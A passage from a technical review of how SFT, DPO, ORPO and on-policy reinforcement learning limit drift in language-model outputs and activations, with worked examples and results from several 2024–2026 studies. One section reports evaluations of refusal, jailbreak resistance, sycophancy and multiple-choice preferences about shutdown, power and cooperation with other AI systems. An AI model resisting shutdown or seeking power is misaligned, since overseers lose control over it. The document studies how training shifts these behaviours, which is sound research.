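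Only the divergence depends on π, and it is smallest when π = π*. The best model is therefore the reference model with each response's probability reweighted by exp(r/β). A larger β keeps these probabilities closer to the reference model's.

Computing Z would require a sum over all possible responses. Rafailov and colleagues avoid this by solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

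They then assume the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which a person prefers response y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Subtracting the two rewards removes Z, because both responses have the same prompt. Replacing π* with the model in training gives the DPO loss:

L_DPO = −log σ(β · m)

m = log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

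The margin m measures how much more the model has raised the probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model. The method doesn't need a reward model, and the model doesn't generate any text during training.

### Why the DPO loss does not bound movement

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicitly built in through the reference model. This is true of the ideal solution π*, but the loss that training minimises depends only on m.

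Suppose the reference model gives both responses a log-probability of −10 and β is 0.1. At the start, the margin m is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Training then lowers the chosen response to −12 and the rejected one to −20. The margin is now −2 − (−10) = 8, and the loss is −log σ(0.8) = 0.37. The loss has almost halved, although the chosen response is now e² ≈ 7.4 times less likely. Log-probabilities of −1,000 and −1,008 would also give a margin of 8, and therefore the same loss.

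The coefficient β provides some restraint, because each update is weighted by σ(−βm), which shrinks as the margin m grows. In the example, this weight falls from 0.50 to 0.31. A larger β makes the updates fade at a smaller margin. With β = 0.1 the loss reaches 0.01 at a margin of 46, and with β = 0.5 at about 9. But if each pair always has the same label, no finite margin minimises the loss, so longer training can keep widening the margin. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes the same point about the rejected response, noting that driving its probability to zero optimises the loss whatever happens to the chosen response.

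During preference training, the log-probability of the preferred response can fall, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement. The paper produced this effect even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses. When the two responses had similar meanings, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. *DPO-Shift* (2025) compared SFT models before and after DPO and found that the average log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses both fell on held-out test data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) says that DPO tends to push both probabilities towards zero. These findings all concern output drift. A fall in the preferred response's probability is not always harmful, since the lost probability may go to equally good responses.

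A likely reason for displacement is that paired responses often share words and topic. In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, SFT on the chosen responses also raised the probability of the rejected ones, so lowering the probability of the rejected responses could well lower that of the chosen ones.

The loss also does not constrain responses outside the dataset. In the next table, a prompt has three possible responses and β is 1. The preference data compare only A (chosen) with B (rejected).

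| Model | A | B | C | DPO loss | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.100 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Tuned, C unchanged | 0.621 | 0.279 | 0.100 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Tuned, C takes over | 0.069 | 0.031 | 0.900 | 0.37 | 1.77 |

Both tuned models have the same ratio of A's probability to B's and therefore the same loss, although one has drifted far more. If C is an unsafe answer, the loss will not reflect the increase in its probability. More comparisons of A with B would not help. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that even with unlimited data, DPO does not constrain the model on responses that the data do not cover.

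*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) uses the same idea to construct cases in which a DPO-trained model has unbounded reverse KL. It adds that the supposed equivalence of DPO and KL-limited reinforcement learning usually relies on the unrealistic assumption that β · log(π/π_ref) matches the true reward for every possible response.

One remedy is to sample responses from the model during training and use them to penalise its KL divergence from the reference model. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) does this with unlabelled responses. It notes that limiting reverse KL does not bound how much more likely a particular response can become. For example, a response's probability could rise from e^(−50) under the reference to 0.01, a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁹, and add only about 0.45 to the divergence.

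Vennemeyer and colleagues write the DPO loss without the reference-model terms. If their code follows that formula, their "DPO" has no reference model. Each update would still raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one, but its weight would depend on the current gap between the two. In standard DPO, the weight depends on how much that gap has changed since training began.

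### ORPO

ORPO keeps the SFT loss on the chosen response and adds a comparison with the rejected one. Hong and colleagues define P(y|x) as the exponential of the average log-probability per token, which prevents long responses from scoring lower merely because they are long. They then use the odds, P/(1 − P):

L_ORPO = L_SFT − λ · log σ(log[odds(y_w|x) / odds(y_l|x)])

In this formula, L_SFT is also a per-token average. Vennemeyer and colleagues give a version that uses the difference in log-probability instead of the odds.

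The SFT term discourages the fall in the DPO example. Suppose both responses are ten tokens long, so that each begins with an average log-probability of −1.0 per token. The chosen response falls to −1.2 and the rejected one to −2.0. The comparison term improves from 0.69 to 0.31, but the SFT term worsens from 1.0 to 1.2. With λ = 0.1, the total loss rises from 1.07 to 1.23, so training would work against this change. The change would lower the total loss only if λ exceeded about 0.52. Hong and colleagues used values from 0.1 to 0.25 for their main models.

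*RainbowPO* (2024) describes the SFT term as regularisation, meaning that it stabilises training. The term stabilises the probability of the chosen responses, which is different from keeping the model near its start. If another model wrote those responses in a different style, the SFT term will pull the model towards that style, just as plain SFT does. Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to turn a pretrained base model into an assistant in a single stage, so they had no earlier safety training to preserve.

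Vennemeyer and colleagues hypothesize that ORPO's SFT term anchors learning in a way that DPO does not. The formula supports a limited version of this hypothesis, since ORPO penalizes making the chosen responses less likely. But it does not limit how likely they can become or constrain the model on other prompts.

### On-policy reinforcement learning

The simplest policy-gradient loss resembles SFT, with a weight on each response:

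L_RL = −E[A(x, y) · log π(y|x)], with y sampled from π

A is the advantage, which measures how a response's reward compares with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt. The gradient is taken only through log π, with the samples held fixed. If A is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, this is SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new ones generated as training proceeds. The formula has no reference model, but training on the model's own samples limits how far the model moves.

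Suppose a maths prompt has four possible answers. A, B and D are correct, with starting probabilities of 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, and C is wrong, with 0.6. Discarding C and rescaling the rest gives 0.75, 0.2475 and 0.0025. *RL's Razor* proves that this rescaled distribution is the closest one to the start, in reverse KL, among all distributions that are always correct. If S is the set of correct answers and p the starting distribution, then any q that is always correct satisfies

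D(q ‖ p) = D(q ‖ p restricted to S) − log p(S)

The last term is fixed, so the total is lowest when q is p restricted to S. In the example, the minimum is −log 0.4 = 0.92. SFT on a dataset where every solution is D would also produce a model that is always correct, but its divergence would be −log 0.001 = 6.9.

*RL's Razor* then argues that policy-gradient training alternates between reweighting the current model's answers by reward and fitting the model to the reweighted answers. This process ends at the always-correct model closest to the start if the reward is binary, the possible models form an exponential family (a mathematically convenient class of distributions), and the fitting errors have a finite sum. The paper concedes that neural networks generally do not form such a family.

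Ordinary gradient steps also depart from this ideal. If the model has a separate adjustable score for each answer, a step on the expected reward changes each score in proportion to π(y) · (R(y) − R̄), where R is the reward and R̄ is its average, here 0.4. The scores of A, B and D rise by 0.18, 0.059 and 0.0006 per unit of step size. A therefore becomes more likely relative to B, and the model does not end up at the exact rescaled distribution. Still, a model that always gave A would have a divergence of only 1.2, compared with 6.9 for one that always gave D. The exact theorem may not carry over to real training, but the basic reason for staying close does: answers that start out rare are rarely sampled, so they receive little reinforcement. With 16 samples per prompt, D has about a 1.6% chance of appearing.

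*RL's Razor* separates the effect of on-policy sampling from that of negative examples by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on chemistry questions with four losses. GRPO and "1–0 Reinforce", which learns only from correct answers, used the model's own samples. SFT and SimPO, a preference loss without a reference model, used fixed data. The two on-policy methods reached the same accuracy as the others with much less KL divergence from the starting model on the new task, whether or not they learned from wrong answers. The GRPO runs had no KL term, so an explicit penalty cannot explain the result.

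On-policy training can still move a model far from its start. Each round samples from the latest version of the model, so a response that becomes slightly more common in one round will be sampled more often in the next. A flawed reward can therefore reinforce a bad habit that was rare at first. Many implementations of GRPO also clip the update, which removes the incentive to change a response's probability by more than, for example, 20% in one round. Clipping measures this change against the model that generated the latest samples, so it limits how fast the model moves but doesn't keep it near its start.

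Adding a KL term does that:

L = −E[A(x, y) · log π(y|x)] + β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

Elcock and colleagues used GRPO with clipping and a KL penalty (β = 0.005). They estimated the divergence from sampled tokens, so the penalty applied to text that the current model wrote in response to the training prompts. In their KL-penalised SFT, the penalty applied to solutions written in advance.

If the model maximised a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones with a KL coefficient β of 0.005, the weight exp(r/β) in the earlier formula for π* would be e²⁰⁰ for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones. The model would almost certainly answer correctly, and the relative probabilities of the correct answers would be the same as in the reference model. A weak KL term therefore barely limits the pursuit of reward, but it favours the solution closest to the reference among those that achieve the reward.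 This only approximates the runs by Elcock and colleagues, because GRPO rescales its rewards and clips its updates.

### From stable outputs to stable activations

Every restraint so far acts on output probabilities. Whether it also keeps the activations in place depends on the layer and the prompt.

Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 10 add a vector v to the residual stream on every maths prompt, and makes layer 25 subtract it. If the layers in between ignore v, the output stays the same, so the change adds nothing to a KL penalty. The activations at layer 20 have still drifted by the full length of v. The loss gives no particular incentive for such a cancelling pair, but it does not discourage one either. A feature penalty at layer 20 would discourage it by penalising the drift there.

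The final layer has much less freedom to change. A model computes its token scores, or logits, as z = W·n, where n is the final activation after normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 4,096 activation dimensions, W has far more rows than columns. If it has full column rank, W·v = 0 only when v = 0. If W also stays frozen and the tuned model produces the same logits from a normalised activation n′, then W·(n′ − n) = 0, so n′ = n and the final normalised activation is unchanged.

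Identical probabilities constrain n almost as tightly as identical logits do. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so n could still move in one direction if W turned that movement into an equal change in every logit. Normalisation also removes the vector's length, so the activation before normalisation could be twice as long without affecting the output.

A low but non-zero divergence is a weaker guarantee. If a thousand tokens each have a probability of one in a million and all their logits rise by 2, the reverse KL is only about 0.008, although a thousand logits have changed substantially. Some directions of n may also have very little effect on any logit, so a large movement along them would barely increase the divergence.

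The argument fails altogether if training changes the unembedding W, because W and the final activations can then rotate together, like h and u in the earlier toy model. Full-parameter runs train W, but LoRA runs often leave it frozen.

*RL's Razor* provides some evidence that a model's outputs and its internal activations can drift by different amounts. In one experiment, a three-layer network was pretrained on images of digits and clothing, then tuned further on digits. The experiment tested which measure best predicted the resulting drop in accuracy on clothing. Forward KL on the digits, which measures output drift, explained 96% of the variation in that drop between runs. Two measures of distance between activations explained 52% and 55%, and their relation to the drop differed between training objectives. If each level of output drift had corresponded to one level of activation drift,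 the activation distances should have predicted the drop about as well as KL did. The network was a small image classifier, so the gap could be larger or smaller in a language model.

A KL penalty can limit changes in activations only indirectly on prompts outside the penalised data. The same weights process every prompt, so limiting how much the model changes on maths may also limit how much it changes elsewhere. Elcock and colleagues found a sign of this in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after tuning on maths. The separation ratio for refusal, measured on prompts unrelated to maths, was 0.87 with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and 0.92 with higher coefficients. They ran each setting only once, so the difference could partly be due to chance.

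The table lists what each loss restrains directly. Shared weights can extend its effect to other inputs.

| Loss | Reference model | Quantity restrained | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | None | None |
| Conditional fine-tuning | None | None | None |
| Inoculation prompting | None | None | None |
| SFT with a KL penalty | Frozen copy of the starting model | Next-token probabilities | Every position in the penalised text, usually the training examples |
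| DPO | Frozen, usually the starting model | Margin between chosen and rejected responses, with updates that fade as it grows | Preference pairs in the dataset |
| ORPO | None | Any fall in the probability of the chosen response | Chosen responses in the dataset |
| On-policy reinforcement learning without a KL term | None | Nothing explicit, though rare responses receive little reinforcement | Training prompts, with the model's own responses |
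| On-policy reinforcement learning with a KL term | Frozen, usually the starting model | Next-token probabilities | Training prompts, with the model's own responses |

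## Measured drift under supervised and preference training

Neither SFT nor DPO includes a term that limits how far activations move, so the movement has to be measured. Two 2026 papers each compare the two losses on a single starting model, and in both, SFT changed the model more. But SFT's learning rate (the multiplier that sets the size of each weight update) was ten times DPO's in both papers, and that alone could produce such a difference.

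### Function calling with Qwen3-1.7B

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, trained Qwen3-1.7B on function calling, where a model turns a user's request into a correctly formatted call to a piece of software. The starting model was probably a chat model, although they describe it as a pretrained base that had received no reinforcement learning. When they first collected wrong answers from it, every one was a "thinking" monologue of the kind that Qwen's chat models write, and the purely pretrained version has a separate name, Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

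SFT and DPO both trained rank-16 LoRA adapters on the attention matrices, with 32 examples per step. SFT used 900 examples of correct calls. DPO used 398 pairs, each with the correct call as the chosen response and a wrong call by the starting model as the rejected one. The appendix lists a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO.

To measure drift, Chen and colleagues ran each model on 500 passages of general text and recorded the residual stream at the last token, in layers 14 and 22 of 28. A sparse autoencoder at each layer described the activation with 50 active features. For every pair of one layer-14 feature and one layer-22 feature, they multiplied the two strengths and averaged the product over the passages, leaving out the smallest products. The 10,000 pairs with the highest averages form the model's co-activation graph, and each pair is an edge. The distance between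 two models is

D = 1 − (edges in both graphs) / (edges in either graph).

If two graphs share 9,700 edges, for example, D = 1 − 9,700/10,300 = 0.058.

Each recipe was trained four times with different random seeds to measure how much runs differ when nothing else changes. The last column of the table counts the runs that ended further from the starting model than any two reruns were from each other.

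| Training | Steps | Distance from start | Distance between reruns | Runs beyond all rerun distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, LoRA | 29 | 0.057–0.062 | 0.034–0.038 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, LoRA | 12 | 0.032–0.034 | 0.030–0.033 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, LoRA | 29 | 0.032–0.036 | 0.030–0.033 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, LoRA | 60 | 0.032–0.037 | 0.029–0.033 | 3 of 4 |
| SFT, all parameters | 29 | 0.308–0.319 | 0.095–0.126 | 4 of 4 |

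SFT with LoRA replaced about 300 of the 10,000 edges, but two SFT runs with only their seeds changed also differed from each other by 175 to 195 edges. A researcher who trained one SFT model and attributed the whole difference to the function-calling data would overstate the data's effect. Most fine-tuning studies compare a single trained model with the model before training and don't measure how much the result varies between seeds.

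At 29 steps, SFT's average distance from the start was 1.8 times DPO's. Switching SFT from LoRA to full-parameter training had a larger effect, moving the graph about five times as far with the same data, number of steps and learning rate.

The SFT finding held on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, where four LoRA runs ended 0.044 to 0.045 from their starting point and 0.022 to 0.026 from each other. It also held on Qwen under several other measures, including the distance between residual-stream vectors at layer 22 and linear CKA. DPO's results depended on the measure. At 29 steps, none of the four DPO runs were distinguishable from the reruns by CKA, two were by residual-stream distance, and three were by average feature strengths.

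DPO could have changed the activations even though it sits at the edge of its rerun range. Suppose every DPO run moves three units in one shared direction and three more in a direction of its own, at right angles to all the others. Each run then ends √18 ≈ 4.2 units from the start, and any two runs are also 4.2 units apart. Because these distances are equal, the comparison would not detect the three units of movement that all the runs share. Chen and colleagues therefore describe such results as non-detections rather than claiming that the drift is zero.

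The graph is also sensitive to tiny numerical differences. When the researchers rebuilt the starting model's graph on another type of GPU, with the same weights and text, it moved by 0.037, further than any DPO run moved it in 29 steps. Rounding differences had presumably reordered the edges near the 10,000 cut-off. An earlier version of the paper compared graphs from different GPU types and reported that more DPO runs stood out as training went on. The researchers withdrew that claim after the pattern disappeared when every graph came from one GPU type.

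Rebuilding a graph on the same type of GPU gives an identical result, so this problem does not affect the figures in the table. But it suggests that almost any change to the weights might produce a distance of about 0.03. If so, most of DPO's measured distance comes from reshuffling near the cut-off, and the ratio of 1.8 understates how much further SFT moved the activations.

Much of SFT's change involved a single layer-22 feature that responds to numbers, whitespace and markup. Many edges from layer-14 features to this feature dropped out of the graph, and the features they had linked were active together less often on these passages. But switching off the layer-14 features affected the layer-22 feature at least as strongly in the SFT model as in the starting model. A changed graph is therefore evidence of drift, but it is not evidence that the computation changed.

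### What four reruns can establish

One of the SFT models lay 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. That standard deviation comes from only six distances among four reruns, so the gap is weaker evidence against chance than it would normally be. Chen and colleagues prove that this test cannot give a p-value below 1/5 with four reruns, however large the gap.

The null hypothesis is that training changes the graph no more than a rerun does. Under this hypothesis, the starting model is interchangeable with the four runs and can be treated as a fifth. In the SFT result, the starting model is further from every run than any two runs are from each other.

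At most one of the five models can be isolated in this way. If models A and C both were, any third model G would have to be further from A than from C and also further from C than from A, which is impossible. Since the five models are interchangeable, the chance that the starting model is the isolated one is at most 1/5. Four runs form six pairs, but the extra pairs do not help because they reuse the same runs.

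With k reruns, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(k + 1), so reaching the conventional threshold of 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 LoRA SFT runs. All of them ended 0.057 to 0.064 from the starting model, while the distances between them ranged from 0.030 to 0.039. This gives p ≤ 1/21, or about 0.048. The calculation assumes that the starting model was drawn from the same process as the runs, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge is artificial because all the runs began from that model.

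Comparing SFT directly with DPO needs fewer runs. At 29 steps, all four SFT runs had moved further than all four DPO runs. If the recipe made no difference, each of the 70 ways of dividing eight runs into two groups of four would be equally likely. Only two of them separate the groups completely, so the probability of complete separation is 2/70, or about 0.03. The researchers calculated this after seeing the result, which slightly weakens it as evidence. I put more weight on the size of the gap, which is five times as wide as the range within either group.

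### Six losses on the same maths solutions

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which was already instruction-tuned. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each of a set of maths problems, and a program marked the answers. The researchers then trained LoRA additions to the attention matrices with each of six losses and compared the total weight updates.

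| Loss | Difference from SFT on all solutions | Cosine with the SFT update |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Uses only the correct solutions | 0.977 |
| RIFT | Weights each solution by its reward | 0.967 |
| Offline GRPO | Weights each solution by its reward relative to others for the same problem | about 0.74 |
| DFT | Multiplies each token's loss by the token's current probability | 0.572 |
| DPO | Compares a chosen solution with a rejected one | about 0.06 |

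The updates from SFT, RFT and RIFT were also similar in size, with norms between 2.82 and 3.04. DPO's update was about 13 times smaller, with a norm of roughly 0.2.

A low cosine between LoRA updates can result from random initialization rather than a difference in what the models learned. LoRA writes each update as a product B·A, where A selects input directions and B determines what the layer adds to its output in response. A is random at the start of training. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated SFT with a different seed, the cosine between the two updates was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate they tried and 0.36 at the highest. The main output directions still agreed almost perfectly, at 0.99, and models halfway between the two runs performed about as well as either.

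That cannot account for DPO's result, since all six losses started from the same random A. The main input directions of the DPO and SFT updates agreed fairly well, at around 0.7, but their main output directions had a cosine of only 0.11. DPO therefore changed the weights differently from SFT. The cosine doesn't measure how far either model's activations moved.

The paper reports how similar the models' activations were on 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. It uses linear CKA, which scores how similarly two models arrange the same inputs. SFT and RIFT stayed above 0.99 at every layer. DPO's similarity to the DFT and Offline GRPO models began near 0.93 and fell to about 0.45 from layer 25 of 36 onwards. In a repeat with Llama-3.2-3B, this similarity fell to about 0.62.

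Both models in each of these comparisons are fine-tuned, so the late-layer CKA of 0.45 between the DPO and DFT models doesn't show how far either one moved from the starting model. It does set a minimum for the larger of the two movements. A CKA of 0.45 corresponds to an angle of 63 degrees. Angles of this kind obey the triangle inequality, so the angles from the starting model to the DPO model and from the starting model to the DFT model must add up to at least 63 degrees. At least one of the two models is therefore about 32 degrees or more from the starting model, which is a CKA of about 0.85 or lower, but the calculation doesn't identify which one.

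The other evidence suggests that DFT and Offline GRPO are the models that moved. DPO's weight update was far smaller, and its GSM8K accuracy stayed close to the starting model's 94.0%, at 93.5% in one evaluation and 94.2% in another. SFT fell to 87.6%, and the other four losses also scored between 87% and 89%. Small weight changes can still cause large changes in activations, so comparing each model's activations directly with the starting model's would be much better evidence.

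According to the paper's abstract, DPO reached the highest accuracy. This is true among the six losses, but it does not show that DPO improved the model. On AIME26, a math competition with 30 problems, DPO scored 30.0% in one evaluation and 13.3% in another, while the starting model scored 16.7%. These differences amount to five problems or fewer.

SFT may have lost accuracy by copying the style of DeepSeek's solutions. The DPO model's median correct AIME solution was 5,100 characters long, compared with 1,100 for the SFT model. All nine of the DPO model's correct solutions included a step that checked the work, while none of the SFT model's three did. The sample is small, but these differences are consistent with how SFT trains a model to imitate whoever wrote its examples.

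### Where in the model SFT causes drift

Chen and colleagues measured only layers 14 and 22 of 28, so they could not detect changes confined to the last few layers. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* suggests that SFT has its greatest effect in those last layers. It compares published pretrained base models with their SFT versions, for Mistral-7B and for OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

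In OLMo2-32B, CKA between the two versions stayed above 0.98 (an angle of at most 11 degrees) up to layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 (about 20 degrees). The mean shift was below 1 in most layers but rose above 12 in the last five. Activations grow with depth, which inflates the mean shift, but CKA and cosine similarity also fell in the late layers.

Some of this pattern is expected, because the last layer inherits the changes made by every layer before it. But the weights in late layers also change more. In a separate fine-tuning run on OLMo2-13B, the weight change rose from about 0.05 in the early layers to over 0.10 in the last. Layers with larger weight changes had lower cosine similarity between the two versions (a correlation of −0.79).

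The drift in the last layers had little effect on general knowledge. Replacing the last fifth of OLMo2-13B's layers with those from the other version lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by only 0.002. The layers that drifted most were also not the best ones to train. On OLMo2-7B, LoRA in a single fifth of the layers, away from both ends, reached 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for LoRA in every layer. Limiting how much the last layers change might therefore reduce task performance only slightly, though the study did not test this for DPO or for refusals.

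### How narrow training data leaves a trace

The training data can matter as much as the loss. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its starting model on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the passages. This average is a vector, and its length is the mean shift.

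The direction of the shift revealed what the model had been trained on. For a Qwen2.5-7B model tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens most closely associated with the shift included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When the researchers added a multiple of the shift to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the model wrote about tripling the risk to make returns.

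They also gave this information to an agent built on GPT-5, which identified the broad subject of training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with each. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. CKA would have missed these traces because it ignores shifts common to all inputs.

Minder and colleagues explain the shift as a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" all the time. To test this, they reset the activations along the shift to their values in the starting model. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models. The loss on general text fell in two of them, a Qwen and a Llama model, so the shift had been making those models worse at predicting such text. The result for the third, a Gemma model, was unclear.

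Mixing general text into the training data greatly reduced the trace. One general passage for every ten training documents made a large difference, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. But the mixing also made models, especially the Llama model, learn the intended false facts less well. Broad chat tuning left little or no readable trace. Drift after a narrow experiment may therefore poorly predict drift after broad safety training.

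Chen and colleagues used 900 function-calling examples for SFT, which are narrow in this sense, and they accept that their SFT result may be a trace of the same kind. The narrow data could also help explain why DPO moved the graph less. Both responses in each of their DPO pairs are function calls, so making function calls more likely in general raises both probabilities. If it raises them by the same factor, the DPO margin does not change. SFT has no rejected response to cancel the effect, so the general shift lowers its loss. The same reasoning applies to the maths runs, where DeepSeek wrote both the chosen and the rejected solutions. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by mixing general text into both kinds of training.

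### Learning rate, data and training length

In both comparisons, the SFT and DPO runs differed in much more than the loss. The number of passes in the table follows from the batch size of 32.

| | Chen and colleagues, SFT | Chen and colleagues, DPO | Nikolich and colleagues, SFT | Nikolich and colleagues, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Training data | 900 examples | 398 pairs | about 75,000 solutions | about 1,800 pairs |
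| Steps compared | 29 | 29 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passes over the data | 1 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 18 |

Learning rate is the most serious of these differences. When Nikolich and colleagues raised SFT's learning rate tenfold, its weight update became about three times as large and changed direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.55 to the original update. If the same factor applies to their main comparison, the learning rate accounts for a factor of three in the 13-fold gap between SFT and DPO. The remaining factor of about four might come from the loss or from the much smaller data set.

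Raising DPO's learning rate to match SFT's made training unstable. The researchers did run SFT at DPO's lower rate to study its weight updates, but they did not report that model's accuracy or activations. Those results would have shown whether SFT at a lower learning rate also stays near the starting model.

Training length is a less likely explanation for the function-calling result. DPO's average distance from the start barely changed between 12 steps (0.033) and 60 steps (0.034). However, a longer run at a low learning rate does not test the effect of a higher one, and the graph may be too coarse to show slow movement at this level.

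DPO may also have moved the model less than SFT simply because the model learned less from it in the same number of steps. After 12 steps, the DPO loss in the function-calling runs had fallen from 0.69 to between 0.62 and 0.65. With β = 0.1, that corresponds to a margin of roughly 0.8 to 1.5, which means the odds of the correct call over the wrong one had risen only about two- to fivefold. The paper gives no function-calling accuracy for the DPO models. SFT's accuracy rose from 53% to 64% on 100 test items, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

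DPO can cause large changes when the training is heavier. Chen and colleagues also examined Tulu 3, a public series of models built from Llama-3.1-8B by full-parameter SFT and then full-parameter DPO on 271,000 pairs. The SFT stage moved the graph by 0.33 and the DPO stage moved it a further 0.20, about six times as far as DPO moved the small Qwen model. SFT again caused the larger change, but there is only one model per stage, and the stages differ in their data and starting points.

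These results support the claim that SFT moves a model further than DPO when both are run in the usual way. They do not show that the DPO loss itself limits drift. A fair test would train SFT on the chosen responses from the DPO pairs, try both losses at several learning rates, repeat each run, and compare activations between models that perform equally well on the task. It would also need safety data, because both direct comparisons trained on ordinary tasks and neither tested whether the models still refused harmful requests.

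## Measured drift under KL penalties and reinforcement learning

KL penalties and on-policy training both tend to keep a model's outputs near those of the starting model, at least on the text they cover. Elcock and colleagues tested how well this protects behaviour unrelated to the training task, and looked for matching changes in the activations. They started with instruction-tuned, safety-trained versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, and trained each on maths problems (MATH) and programming problems (TACO) in separate runs. Some runs used SFT on reference solutions, with or without a KL penalty, and others used GRPO.

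### Fifteen behaviours before and after training

The tests covered 15 behaviours, including refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around refusals), truthfulness, sycophancy, toxicity and instruction following. For six of the 15, the tests used multiple-choice questions on topics such as shutdown, gaining power and cooperating with other AI systems. These questions measure which answer a model prefers, but the model may act differently.

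Four models and 15 behaviours give 60 comparisons with the starting models. Each comparison averages the maths run and the programming run.

| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute shift, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Comparisons equivalent to the starting model | 32 | 47 |
| Comparisons shifted | 18 | 3 |
| Comparisons indeterminate | 10 | 10 |

Elcock and colleagues called a result equivalent only if the data ruled out a change of more than five points in either direction. This standard is stricter than finding no significant difference, which can happen when a test has too few questions.

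SFT's shifts ranged from −26.00 to +18.44 points, and the largest were in safety and in the multiple-choice questions about control. GRPO's three clear shifts were all in Llama-3.1-8B, which became better at refusing jailbreaks and less likely to endorse stereotypes, but hallucinated more.

Of the 60 SFT comparisons, 28 moved in the desirable direction, 30 moved in the undesirable direction and two did not move. The mean absolute shift measures only how much behaviour changed, so a developer would also need the direction of each shift to know whether the model got worse.

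Averaging also hides some of the change. If a behaviour rises by six points after maths training and falls by six after programming, the average change is zero. Many of the 15 scores also combine several smaller tests. On these, SFT's mean absolute shift was 8.76 points, and individual shifts ranged from −67.6 to +42.6. Each combination of model, method and dataset was run only once, so the equivalence tests account for the limited number of test questions but not for variation between training seeds.

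### What else differed between SFT and GRPO

The GRPO runs also included a KL penalty, so their smaller shifts could come from the penalty, from training on the model's own responses, or from both. The learning rate and number of steps differed too.

| | SFT, maths | GRPO, maths | SFT, code | GRPO, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | none | 0.005 | none | 0.005 |
| Peak learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
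| Steps | 351 | 150 | 420 | 200 |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 2.6 | 10 | 8.4 |

The KL penalty is probably not the main cause. In *RL's Razor*, GRPO without a KL term still caused less output drift than SFT at the same accuracy. But Elcock and colleagues did not run GRPO without the penalty, so they cannot separate its effect from that of on-policy training in their results.

Learning rate is a more serious problem. The optimizer, AdamW, rescales each gradient, so the size of an update depends mostly on the learning rate. The sum of the learning rates over all steps therefore roughly limits how far the weights can move. GRPO's rate was constant, while SFT's rose briefly and then decayed along a cosine curve. If it decayed to zero, SFT's total was about 4.7 times GRPO's on maths and 2.1 times on code. SFT's mean behavioural shift was 3.2 times GRPO's, which is between those two ratios.

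That match may be a coincidence, because drift does not grow in proportion to the learning rate. In the maths runs by Nikolich and colleagues, raising the learning rate tenfold made SFT's weight update only about three times as large. Learning rate could explain a good part of the gap between SFT and GRPO, but probably not all of it. A GRPO run without the KL term and an SFT run at GRPO's learning rate would help show how much the KL term and the learning rate each contribute.

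### Raising the KL weight

The comparison of SFT with KL-penalised SFT is cleaner, because both used the same data, learning rate and number of steps. Elcock and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on both datasets with three values of the KL weight β. The table covers 112 comparisons, or 28 individual test scores for each combination of model and dataset.

| KL weight β | Mean absolute shift, in points | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
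|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The weakest penalty had little effect, and the number of shifted scores rose by one. This agrees with the earlier single-token calculation, in which a weight of 0.05 barely restrained the model. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the mean shift was about half that of plain SFT.

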